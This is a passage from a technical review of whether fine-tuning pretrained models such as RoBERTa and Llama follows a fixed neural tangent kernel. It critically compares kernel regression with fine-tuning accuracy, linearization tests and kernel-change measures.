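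### Transfer when features can move

Other theorists let the network learn features in pretraining and then ask whether it should keep learning them. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, give each stage its own richness parameter, $\gamma_1$ for the source task and $\gamma_2$ for the target task. A stage becomes lazy as its parameter tends to zero. They use "fine-tuning" only for the case where $\gamma_2$ tends to zero, so by their definition fine-tuning is kernel regression with a kernel shaped by pretraining.

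Their clearest result is for a linear network with random inputs in $D$ dimensions, where each task consists of learning one direction. With unlimited source data, pretraining stretches the kernel along the source direction by an amount $s=\sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2}-1$. Let $a$ be the alignment between the source and target directions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and let $\nu<1$ be the number of target examples divided by $D$. After some rearranging, the test loss is

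$$\mathcal L=(1-\nu)\left[1-a^2+\frac{a^2}{(1+s\nu)^2}\right]$$

Without pretraining, the loss would be $1-\nu$. With $\nu=0.2$ and $s=10$, pretraining on an identical task reduces the loss from 0.8 to 0.09. Pretraining on a half-aligned task ($a=0.5$) reduces it only to 0.62, and pretraining on an unrelated task leaves it at 0.8. In this idealized case, learning features during pretraining never increases the loss.

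Pretraining on limited source data can hurt performance on the target task, because the network also stretches the kernel along a direction that reflects noise in the source sample. If the target task happens to overlap with that noise, pretraining still helps when target examples are scarce, but with enough of them the network would do better if trained from scratch.

Extremely rich pretraining is risky even with plenty of source data, because it can collapse the kernel onto a single direction. Lazy fine-tuning cannot restore the lost directions, so the loss is then $1-a^2$ no matter how many target examples there are. For a task with alignment $a = 0.5$, this loss is 0.75, whereas a network without pretraining reaches 0.5 once it has half as many examples as input dimensions.

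For nonlinear networks, Lauditi and colleagues combine theory with simulations of two-layer networks 20,000 units wide. Pretraining on a linear function helped the network learn a quadratic one. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help it learn a quadratic, because the network had learned complicated features that were unnecessary for the simpler task. In the linear-to-quadratic case, a larger $\gamma_2$ sped up early progress on the target task but made the network forget more of the source task, and an intermediate value worked best for both. In general, they find that feature learning on the target task tends to help when target data are scarce or when poor source data have left the network with bad features, but can be harmful when target data are plentiful.

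These results come from small networks on simple tasks, and the closed formulas hold only for linear networks. The results still show that lazy fine-tuning is compatible with feature-learning pretraining, and that a lazy second stage is sometimes the better choice. They don't establish that fine-tuning is lazy in practice.

### Reuse, feature by feature

The lazy and feature-learning regimes sound like properties of a whole training run. In Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, the distinction applies to each feature separately. Like Anguita and colleagues, they study diagonal linear networks, and they ask which solution gradient descent finds when many would fit the fine-tuning data. The answer is the one with the lowest total penalty. If pretraining gave a feature the coefficient $\beta_{\text{pre}}$, and the new output weights start near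 zero, then using that feature with coefficient $\beta$ after fine-tuning costs

$$P=|\beta_{\text{pre}}|\;q\!\left(\frac{2\beta}{|\beta_{\text{pre}}|}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}(z/2)$$

Two numbers describe how this penalty behaves. Its order is the power of $\beta$ with which it grows locally. An order of 2 corresponds to the squared penalty of lazy training, and an order of 1 to the sparse solutions of feature learning. Its dependence on pretraining is the corresponding power of $\beta_{\text{pre}}$. A dependence of $-1$ means that doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the cost of using the feature. The formula gives these values:

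| Pretrained coefficient, relative to the one needed | Order | Dependence on pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| equal | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| one tenth | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| one hundredth | 1.23 | −0.23 |

The two numbers always add up to 1. Lippl and Lindsey call this a conservation law, and it holds here because doubling both coefficients doubles the penalty. A network can therefore become sparser only by relying less on pretraining. This change is gradual, so there is a wide middle range in which fine-tuning tends to reuse features from pretraining, but only a few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection, and it is neither lazy nor fully feature-learning.

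So a single fine-tuning run can stay in the lazy regime for a feature that pretraining made strong while learning another almost from scratch. In simulations with ReLU networks, Lippl and Lindsey found that this flexibility does not always help. When the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks used exactly the same features, regression with the fixed tangent kernel generalized better than full fine-tuning. When the tasks shared only some features, full fine-tuning did better than training just the output layer.

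They also tested image networks pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned to distinguish two others. Shrinking all the weights of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, before fine-tuning improved its accuracy. Its activations then occupied fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, nearly all of them from the pretrained network, as nested feature selection would predict. A Vision Transformer showed the same pattern without any rescaling, and rescaling it in either direction lowered its accuracy. The theory covers neither architecture, and for ReLU networks it assumes an explicit penalty on weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. The Transformer result is only suggestive for language models.

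### The assumption that divides the results

The analyses by Malladi et al. and Lauditi et al. can both start from an infinitely wide network that learned features during pretraining, but they differ in how large they assume its remaining error on the new task to be. If the network's output derivatives tend to zero as its width grows, the tangent features stop moving and fine-tuning becomes lazy. If the error stays at a fixed size, the features keep moving unless fine-tuning is made lazy by rescaling the output or lowering the learning rate. Sun and Raskutti avoid requiring vanishing derivatives only by assuming implausibly lazy pretraining. The theoretical case for kernel behavior in language models therefore depends on the natural-task premise that these derivatives vanish, and average output derivatives between 0.25 and 0.56 in the two RoBERTa models give little reason to take it for granted.

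## Kernel regression used in place of fine-tuning

The simplest test of the kernel account is to compute a pretrained model's eNTK, solve the kernel regression and compare its accuracy with that of fine-tuning. This shows only whether kernel regression matches fine-tuning's accuracy.

### The precedent in image classification

The comparison that inspired the work on language models came from image recognition. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, took ResNets that had been pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection and gave them new, random output layers. They then tried three ways of using each network on a new dataset: fine-tuning all of it, kernel regression with the eNTK, and linear regression on the last layer's activations. The test error rates were:

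| Dataset and network | Last-layer regression | eNTK regression | Fine-tuning | Share of the distance the eNTK closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 83% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 66% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 67% |

The kernel came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning every time. The gradient of an output with respect to the output layer's weights is the last layer's activations, so last-layer regression uses one part of the tangent features, and the eNTK adds the gradients of all the earlier layers. Those extra gradients close between 66% and 83% of the gap between last-layer regression and fine-tuning, so they contain a lot of information that the final activations lack. The match is still far from exact, and on CIFAR-10 the kernel's error rate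 is 56% higher than fine-tuning's.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to predict how well kernel regression generalizes, but they also asked why pretraining improves the kernel. They found that pretraining makes the correct labels easier to express in terms of the kernel's leading eigenvectors, which regression learns from few examples. This benefit outweighs a less favorable decay in the eigenvalues.

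### The RoBERTa experiments

Malladi and colleagues extended the comparison to language, using RoBERTa-base and 14 classification tasks. Eight tasks involve a single piece of text, such as a film review or a question. The other six involve a pair of texts, as in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they drew five training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64, plus three with 512 for a smaller set of comparisons. They chose the settings for both methods using a validation set as large as the training set.

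A task with $C$ classes has $C$ outputs, and the regression treats each output on each example as a separate data point. With $N$ training examples, the kernel matrix therefore has $CN$ rows and columns. TREC has six classes, so 512 examples per class give 3,072 examples and a matrix with 18,432 rows. The size of the matrix is one reason the experiments stay small.

The researchers add the kernel's output to the pretrained model's output, but the two are on different scales because the regression targets are zeros and ones while the pretrained model produces unnormalized scores. So they multiply the targets by a factor chosen on the validation set. The options range from 10 to 10,000 and also include infinity, which means leaving out the pretrained output. A reported kernel score can therefore come from a classifier without the pretrained output, whereas the derivation always includes it.

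The table gives the average scores for prompt-based fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, then for the matching kernel. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for MRPC and QQP, where they are F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall).

| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 44.6 / 43.6 | 45.8 / 46.0 | 53.5 / 49.8 |
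| MR (sentiment) | 83.4 / 84.7 | 85.8 / 86.4 | 88.8 / 88.0 |
| CR (sentiment) | 93.3 / 93.2 | 94.3 / 93.7 | 94.3 / 94.4 |
| MPQA (opinion polarity) | 83.3 / 76.4 | 84.8 / 81.2 | 88.5 / 84.4 |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 88.5 / 88.6 | 92.9 / 91.4 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| TREC (question type) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |
| AG News (news topic) | 84.2 / 82.1 | 86.8 / 85.6 | 89.9 / 88.4 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
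| SNLI (entailment) | 65.7 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 65.5 | 83.9 / 74.6 |
| QNLI (entailment) | 62.1 / 60.1 | 72.8 / 67.3 | 81.9 / 76.1 |
| RTE (entailment) | 60.0 / 60.0 | 68.9 / 66.5 | 76.3 / 74.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 62.1 / 58.2 | 69.2 / 66.4 | 75.2 / 72.0 |

On binary sentiment tasks, the two methods score almost the same. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning scores 89.7 on SST-2 and the kernel 89.2. On MR, the kernel is slightly ahead at both of the smaller sizes. Malladi and colleagues suggest this may be because the regression can give odd training examples less weight. The kernel does much worse than fine-tuning on TREC (77.8 against 93.2) and SNLI (65.5 against 77.3). Fine-tuning with Adam scores within 4 points of fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, and the kernels for Adam also do much worse than fine-tuning on SNLI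 and MNLI.

### What more data does to the gap

On MNLI, the gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression grows from 6.2 points with 16 examples per class to 8.3 with 64 and 11.0 with 512. On MRPC, it grows from 0.5 to 3.6 to 8.5. On TREC, it shrinks from 24.3 to 15.4 to 9.0, but fine-tuning is nearly perfect there with 512 examples per class, which leaves little room for a larger gap. Without TREC, the average gap across the remaining 13 tasks rises from 2.3 to 3.2 to 4.1 points.

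The difference looks larger when measured in training data. On MNLI, SNLI, TREC, MRPC and (barely) MPQA, the kernel with 512 examples per class scores lower than fine-tuning with 64.

One plausible explanation is that a larger dataset lets fine-tuning build features that the pretrained gradients lack. But the training runs also get longer, because the number of steps is proportional to the number of examples. An MNLI run goes from about 1,500 steps to about 49,000, and the natural-task theorem covers only a fixed number of steps.

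On MNLI, the kernel achieves a larger share of fine-tuning's improvement as the number of training examples grows. RoBERTa-base scores 48.1 on the task before any training. The kernel achieves 44% of fine-tuning's improvement over that score with 16 examples per class, 60% with 64, and 64% with 512. The gap in points still widens because fine-tuning's total improvement grows. On MRPC, however, the kernel's share falls from 98% to 82%. These results suggest that the kernel is a good substitute for fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of an easy task, but a poorer one when there is a lot of room for the model to improve.

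### Two ways of counting successes

Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel consistently solves 12 of the 14 tasks and comes within 10% of fine-tuning on 10 of them. For the first count, the kernel is tested on each sampled training set separately and passes if its score is at least 90% of fine-tuning's. The second count is based on average scores, requires the kernel to be within 10% at both 16 and 64 examples per class, and includes the kernel for Adam as well as the one for gradient descent.

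The exact number depends on such choices. Applying the 90% rule to the table's averages at 16 and 64 examples gives 11 tasks that pass, while TREC, MNLI and SNLI fail. MNLI fails by half a percentage point at 16 examples.

A more serious problem is that, on some tasks, a method could reach 90% of fine-tuning's score after learning almost nothing. On SST-2 with 16 examples, that threshold is 80.1%, and the pretrained model already scores 79.0% without fine-tuning. On RTE, the threshold is 54.0%, while the pretrained model scores 53.1% and guessing would give about 50%.

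Measuring the share of fine-tuning's improvement that the kernel achieves avoids this problem and changes the ranking. With 64 examples per class, that share is 95% on SST-2, 85% on RTE, 77% on TREC, 60% on MNLI and 57% on SNLI. TREC has the largest gap in points, but by this measure the kernel does worse on the two large entailment tasks, MNLI and SNLI.

### Taking the prompt away

Malladi and colleagues ran the same comparison for standard fine-tuning, which adds a new classification layer and uses no prompt. In this setting, the kernel falls much further behind fine-tuning. With 64 examples per class, the gap grows from 0.5 to 7.9 points on SST-2 and from 0.6 to 10.1 on CR. The largest gap they highlight, 16 points on QQP, is less reliable because the kernel's score there has a standard deviation of 19 points across the five training sets.

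The results with 512 examples per class are more informative because, with that much data, fine-tuning does nearly as well without a prompt as with one on most tasks. Each cell again shows fine-tuning first and the kernel second.

| Task | With a prompt | With a new layer |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.0 / 91.0 | 91.4 / 85.9 |
| MNLI | 78.4 / 67.4 | 77.8 / 57.6 |
| RTE | 76.3 / 74.2 | 70.9 / 55.7 |
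| AG News | 89.9 / 88.4 | 90.1 / 89.1 |
| TREC | 97.2 / 88.2 | 97.2 / 93.3 |

On MNLI, removing the prompt lowers fine-tuning's score by less than a point and the kernel's by ten. Fine-tuning apparently makes up for the missing prompt in some way that regression on the initial gradients cannot. Feature learning would explain this, although the scores alone are not proof.

The exceptions are AG News, where the prompt makes almost no difference to the kernel, and TREC, where the kernel does better without it at all three sizes. Wei and colleagues' image networks had new output layers too, and the kernel still came fairly close to fine-tuning. So a prompt often helps the kernel a great deal, but the kernel can sometimes perform well without one.

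A second set of experiments keeps the fill-in-the-blank format and varies the wording, with 16 examples per class on six tasks. On SST-2, replacing the handwritten prompts with ones found by automatic search made little difference, with fine-tuning scoring 89.2 and the kernel 88.6. The researchers also tried "null prompts", which add no words. For SST-2, the input is then just the review followed by the blank, and the model still chooses between "great" and "terrible". Fine-tuning's score fell from 89.0 to 88.1, while the kernel's fell from 88.3 to 78.3.

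This is the cleanest result in the paper because the model, the reviews and the candidate words stay the same. Leaving "It was" out of the prompt opens a gap of nearly ten points between kernel regression and fine-tuning. The effect is smaller on the other two sentiment tasks, at 4.1 points on MR and 1.7 on CR. RTE and QQP show no clear gap with null prompts, but fine-tuning itself learns little on those tasks from so few examples.

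### Do unnatural prompts explain the failures?

Malladi and colleagues propose that the kernel fails where the prompt does not turn the task into something like pretraining, which is what the natural-task premise requires. They go through the prompts of the difficult tasks and find a fault in each:

- For TREC, the prompt is only a blank and a colon in front of the question, which says little about sorting questions by type.
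- For MNLI and SNLI, the blank sits between two sentences, and filling it with "Maybe" often makes the result ungrammatical.
- For QNLI, the first text is often a question without a yes-or-no answer, yet the choices are "Yes" and "No".
- For MPQA, "It was great" follows an expression of one or two words instead of a full sentence.

These are reasonable observations, but the researchers made them after seeing which tasks failed, and most prompts have some awkward feature if one looks for it. A proper test would be to write better prompts for the failed tasks and check whether kernel regression then matches fine-tuning. The wording experiments leave out TREC, MNLI, SNLI and MPQA. On QNLI, which they include, the automatically found prompt lowered both scores and left the gap at 2.0 points.

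On TREC, with 64 examples per class, the kernel scores 77.8 with the prompt and 81.9 with a new layer instead. This is some independent evidence that this particular prompt is bad.

The entailment tasks fit the explanation poorly. RTE uses the same template as MNLI and SNLI, minus the "Maybe", and there the kernel performs about as well as fine-tuning. The pretrained model's scores suggest that "Maybe" is not the cause of the difference. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 48.1 on MNLI and 49.8 on SNLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. On RTE and QNLI, where guessing would give about 50%, it scores only 53.1 and 51.2. If a suitable prompt is one that lets the pretrained model nearly solve the task, the kernel should do better on MNLI and SNLI than on RTE and QNLI, but it does worse. Malladi and colleagues call this a deeper mystery.

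*RoCoFT* (Kowsher, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2024), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, also points to the prompt templates, but its discussion of limitations attributes the failures to the complexity and distribution of the data. That explanation is even harder to test, because the paper does not define complexity in a way that would have identified the difficult tasks in advance.

### Valuing data without retraining

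Kernel regression can be useful even as an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning if it takes little enough compute. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, use it to estimate how much each training example contributes to a fine-tuned model's accuracy. They measure this contribution with the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average gain in accuracy from adding the example to subsets of every size drawn from the other training data.

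Computing Shapley values exactly would require fine-tuning a model on every possible subset of the training set. The usual shortcut is to shuffle the training set, add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition, and average each example's effect over many shuffles. With 500 examples, a single shuffle still takes 500 fine-tuning runs.

Their method, FreeShap, replaces each of these runs with a kernel regression on the examples added so far. The kernel matrix for any subset is a block of the matrix for the full training set, so FreeShap does the heavy kernel computation only once. The regression leaves out the pretrained model's output, so it treats the kernel purely as a classifier.

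The researchers checked the estimates against Shapley values from actual prompt-based fine-tuning of BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, using training sets of 500 examples. Across 50 examples from each set, the correlation was 0.70 on SST-2, 0.57 on MR, 0.84 on MRPC and 0.78 on RTE. A competing approximation that trains for only one pass over the data had correlations between 0.28 and 0.68.

This comparison tests the kernel account more strictly than a single accuracy figure would, because the kernel has to respond to particular training examples much as fine-tuning does. The correlation of 0.57 shows some agreement, but it accounts for only about a third of the variance. Some of the mismatch may come from the reference values, which are estimated from random shuffles.

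FreeShap was also useful in practice. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, it found the wrong ones faster than the competing methods in seven of eight experiments. It did less well at choosing a very small training set. On MR, the top 2% of examples by FreeShap score improved accuracy by 19.5 points, while a random 2% improved it by 19.7. At 10%, the gains were 22.2 points with FreeShap and 15.3 with random selection. The researchers extended some of the tests to Llama 2, a generative model, but only for classification. They left text generation for later work because a model that writes one word after another has no single output to use in the regression.

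Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel for prediction, but they estimate how well different fine-tuning choices will perform by looking at the kernel's properties, without running the regression.

### A test on a larger generative model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, compared the accuracy of kernel regression and fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a generative model with 64 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples from each dataset in finance, law and psychology. The tasks still have short, fixed answers, such as the sentiment of a financial news item. Kernel regression reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy in all three fields, which they take as further evidence that a fixed kernel describes the training well.

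The same paper reports how the model does with no fine-tuning. Averaging those scores within each field shows how little the 90% rule establishes here:

| Field | No training | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 72.5 | 77.3 | 71.6 |
| Law | 58.9 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| Psychology | 78.8 | 85.1 | 88.4 |

The pretrained model would pass the test in every field without any fine-tuning. In finance, fine-tuning gained almost 5 points, while the kernel scored slightly below the pretrained model. In law, fine-tuning made the model worse, mostly because of a 19-point drop on a dataset about contracts, so matching fine-tuning there does not show that the kernel works well. Both methods improved on the pretrained model only in psychology, which had a single dataset, and there the kernel scored 3 points higher than fine-tuning. These results provide little evidence for the kernel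 account, though they do not count against it.

The paper's main purpose is to select extra training data. Its method, NTK-Selector, scores general-purpose examples by their average kernel similarity to the 1,000 examples from the target field and adds the best 9,000 to the training set. Averaged over eight tasks, the resulting Llama model scored 76.6, compared with 68.7 for fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples alone. Adding 9,000 random examples instead gave 74.3, and choosing them by similarity of the model's internal activations gave 74.9, so the kernel adds about 2 points over either method. This suggests that the initial gradients contain information about which data will help, which is a weaker claim than that training follows the kernel.

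### Different models with the same accuracy

Equal accuracy would not show that the two methods reach their answers in the same way. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning gets 10.3% of the SST-2 test sentences wrong and the kernel gets 10.8% wrong. With these error rates, they could disagree on as little as 0.5% of the test set, if the kernel misses every sentence that fine-tuning misses, or as much as 21.1%, if they have no errors in common. Two models can also choose the same word for every sentence but assign it quite different probabilities, which accuracy does not measure.

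Nor does accuracy single out one kernel. Kowsher and colleagues computed a kernel from just one row of each weight matrix they train, which amounts to less than 0.1% of RoBERTa-base's weights. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, it scored 89.5, against 89.2 for the full kernel. The two kernels describe different kinds of training, one in which every weight moves and one in which almost none do, and the scores cannot tell them apart. This is partly because the kernels resemble each other. Once rescaled to the same overall size, they differ by 5% to 15% on most tasks. Where their scores do diverge, as on MRPC (72.2 against 79.2), the full kernel is closer to fine-tuning. (The paper's figures for full fine-tuning and the full kernel are the same as Malladi and colleagues', so they are not an independent replication.)

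On AG News with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning with Adam scores 86.8, and kernel regression with Adam's two kernels scores 85.9 and 86.2. Despite these similar scores, Malladi and colleagues found, by examining the fine-tuned models directly, that training with Adam had not shown kernel behavior. They suspect the learning rate was the reason. A very small one might have kept training close to the kernel and still solved the task, but a larger one did better on the validation set.

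## Measurements of whether training follows the kernel

Malladi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models separately for linearization and for fixed features to find out whether training had followed the kernel.

### The two tests

The linearization test evaluates the linearized model at the fine-tuned weights $\theta_T$ and measures its accuracy on the test inputs. If fine-tuning is nearly linear, this accuracy should be close to the fine-tuned model's.

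In the fixed-features test, the researchers compute the kernel on held-out inputs at the pretrained weights and again at the fine-tuned weights. They measure the size of each entry's change relative to the entry itself, then average over the whole matrix.

The two tests are connected. With $\theta_s=\theta_0+s(\theta_T-\theta_0)$ for the points on the straight line between the two sets of weights, the linearized model's error is exactly

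$$f(x;\theta_T)-f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_T)=\int_0^1\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s)-\phi(x),\ \theta_T-\theta_0\big\rangle\,ds$$

If the tangent features were the same everywhere on the line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, the error would be zero. A large error therefore proves that the features differ somewhere on that line, regardless of the kernel test's result.

### How much of the gain is linear

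These are average accuracies across seven tasks for RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned with Adam on 64 examples per class. The last column is the linearized model's improvement over the pretrained model, divided by the fine-tuned model's improvement.

| Task | Pretrained | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (sentiment) | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
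| MR (sentiment) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI (entailment) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

The linear part of the weight change accounts for practically all of the gain in accuracy on two-class sentiment tasks, but well under half of it on the entailment tasks. Linearized scores on the entailment tasks are 13 to 20 points below those from fine-tuning, a gap much larger than their standard deviations of about 5 points across training sets.

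The limits of the tangent features don't fully explain the linearized models' poor entailment results. Kernel regression is also a linearized model, but its weight change is chosen to suit the linearization (though the version with the best validation score sometimes leaves out the pretrained output). With the gradient-descent kernel, it scored 67.3 on QNLI, 60.4 on MNLI and 65.5 on SNLI, 5 to 9 points above the linearized models in the table, so better linear solutions existed. Fine-tuning instead reached weights where the real network does well but its linear approximation does not.

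With 16 examples per class, the contrast is sharper. On MNLI, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.1 to 56.8, but the linearized model scored 43.6, lower than the model before fine-tuning. On SNLI, the linearized model scored 47.2, compared with 49.8 before fine-tuning and 64.6 after. But on MR, the linearized model beat the fine-tuned one, 84.3 to 81.3. The two models must therefore disagree on at least 3% of the MR test set, so the linearization is not perfect there.

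The fine-tuned and linearized models can differ more in their probabilities than in their accuracies. If the score for "great" minus the score for "terrible" is 0.5 in the fine-tuned model and 3 in the linearized one, both choose "great", but with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.95. This difference may not matter for a classifier, but it would for a model that writes text, because such a model samples from its probabilities.

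### Where the count of eight comes from

Malladi and colleagues used the measurements to judge whether each task shows kernel behavior. A run passes the linearization test if the linearized model achieves at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and it passes the fixed-features test if the kernel's mean relative change stays below 2.0. They conclude that 8 of the 14 tasks consistently show kernel behavior, and all 8 are among the 12 that kernel regression solves. They say they chose these thresholds by hand for ease of presentation, and they urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

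Some of the results depend on the 50% threshold. Going by the averages in the table, a threshold of 70% would remove SST-5, and a threshold of one third would add QNLI. MNLI would also pass the linearization test at one third, but it still wouldn't count because kernel regression does not solve it. RTE is also doubtful, because the paper describes its linearization as not very strong. It is one of the eight by elimination, since five tasks fail consistently (TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA) and AG News fails under Adam.

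The threshold of 2.0 for change in the kernel is very lenient. The mean relative change is exactly 2.0 if every kernel entry triples, so the two-weight model trained to a target of 3 would be exactly at the threshold. With gradient descent and 64 examples per class, seven of the eight single-text tasks are below 2.0, and only TREC exceeds it, at 9.63. A threshold of 1.0 would also exclude Subj (1.04) and AG News (1.74). At 0.5, only MR (0.37) and MPQA (0.44) would pass, and MPQA already fails on another criterion.

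The threshold is so lenient that it hardly separates the tasks. Under Adam, the kernel's mean relative change was 0.34 on SST-2 and 0.62 on SNLI, both well within the threshold for "fixed features." But the linearized model achieved 93% of the gain on SST-2 and only 26% on SNLI, so on SNLI the tangent features must have changed in a way that mattered.

The count gives a rough sorting of the tasks, with good evidence for kernel behavior on two-class sentiment, mixed evidence on SST-5 and poor evidence on entailment. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also read these results as showing that ordinary fine-tuning is not always linear, so they add a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point.

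### AG News and the learning rate

AG News passes every test except linearization under Adam. Its kernel changed by about 1.5 in those runs, which is within the threshold but more than on any other task with readable results in the same tests.

Malladi and colleagues suspect that the learning rate explains why the linearized model does worse on AG News. They tried three rates for Adam, from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, and kept whichever did best on the validation set. Larger steps tend to move the weights further from their starting point, and the leading term that the linear approximation omits grows with the square of that distance. Rerunning AG News at rates well below $10^{-5}$ would test whether smaller steps close the gap.

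The learning rate also affects the accuracy of a related approximation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a second-order Taylor expansion to predict a model's loss on its original pretraining data after fine-tuning on computer code. The prediction is close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but it increasingly overestimates the loss as the rate grows. This does not establish whether the outputs remain linear in the weights, because cross-entropy is not a quadratic function of the outputs, so the expansion could fail even if they do. The approximation was also more accurate for models pretrained at higher learning rates.

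If the explanation is right, kernel behavior is a property of a training run, not of a model and a task. Practitioners choose learning rates by validation score, which does not specifically favor runs that stay linear.

### The direction of the kernel in larger models

RoBERTa-base is small, and it fills in blanks where current models write text. Wang and colleagues, the developers of NTK-Selector, measured the kernel during the fine-tuning of models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They found that its size changes but its direction hardly does. To compare directions, they treat each kernel matrix as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the vectors before and after training:

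$$\cos(K_0,K_t)=\frac{\langle K_0,K_t\rangle}{\|K_0\|\,\|K_t\|}$$

They call training "NTK-like" if this similarity stays above $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. These values were computed on 100 inputs after ten passes over a financial sentiment dataset. IA3 trains only a set of scaling factors for the activations.

| Model | LoRA | IA3 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
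| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.9991 | 0.9988 | 0.9961 |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9915 | 0.9992 | 0.9883 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 0.9853 |

The kernel changed direction most when all the weights were trained. Results were similar for Llama and Qwen with LoRA on legal, medical and psychological data. The lowest value there after ten passes through the data was 0.979, for Qwen on medical questions.

A change in the kernel's size alone does little harm to the kernel account. If every entry triples, gradient descent follows the same path three times as fast. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for kernels that also turn slightly. They split the current kernel into a multiple of the original and a remainder, $K_t=a(t)K_0+R(t)$, and then measure time on a clock that runs at speed $a(t)$. On that clock, training follows the original kernel plus a disturbance whose size, relative to $\|K_0\|$,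 is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

Because of the square root, a similarity close to 1 still allows a sizable disturbance. At a similarity of 0.99 ($\epsilon=0.01$), the disturbance can be 14% of the kernel's overall size, and at Qwen's 0.9853 it can be 17%. If a few directions account for most of that size, a disturbance of 14% may be larger than the kernel's combined size in all the remaining directions. The theorem also assumes gradient descent with very small steps, so it does not cover Adam.

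The kernel in these experiments is an approximation. The exact kernel has an entry for every pair of outputs on every pair of inputs, and a language model has one output for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Wang and colleagues therefore use the gradient of the sum of all the outputs. This sum can change without affecting the model's probabilities, because adding the same amount to every output leaves them unchanged. Its gradient is informative only if the gradients of different outputs are nearly orthogonal, in which case the resulting kernel is close to the sum of a separate kernel for each output. They report an average cosine of about 0.02 between these gradients, but even such small overlaps could add up because each output has many thousands of others to overlap with. Better evidence for the approximation is that it ranks pairs of inputs in almost the same order as the standard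 kernel, with correlations between 0.957 and 0.999.

Wang and colleagues also point to the success of their data selection, which relies on the initial kernel remaining a good guide throughout training. On Qwen3-8B, adding the 9,000 examples that NTK-Selector chose raised the average score over eight tasks to 78.6, from 74.4 with the target field's data alone. Adding random examples instead lowered it to 72.9. But a method that compares only short word sequences, without gradients, reached 77.7. The kernel is useful for choosing data, but NTK-Selector's 0.9-point lead over this simpler method is weak evidence that training follows the kernel.

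### Three changes to a small kernel

Mean relative change and cosine similarity can give opposite impressions of the same change. The table shows three ways a kernel on two inputs might change during training. Each input has a similarity of 10 with itself.

| Similarity with itself | Similarity between the two inputs | Mean relative change | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 30 | 9 → 27 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
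| 10 → 10 | 9 → 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| 10 → 10 | 0.1 → 1 | 4.50 | 0.996 |

In the top row, every entry of the kernel triples, which only speeds up gradient descent. The mean relative change is at the threshold for failure, although the cosine similarity between the original and tripled kernels is 1.

The middle row is the most serious change of the three, though it looks harmless on both measures. The speed at which the model learns different answers for the two inputs depends on the eigenvalue $10-9=1$, which falls to $10-9.9=0.1$, so learning to tell them apart takes ten times as long. Cosine similarity barely changes because nearly all of the matrix reflects what the inputs have in common. Fine-tuning data often has this form, since every example may share the same instructions and format.

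In the bottom row, the two inputs start out almost unrelated, so a small absolute change in their similarity is a very large relative change, although the eigenvalues change by only about 9%. Entries near zero may explain some of the extreme values in Malladi and colleagues' results. TREC's average of 9.63 has a standard deviation of 13.36 across the five training sets.

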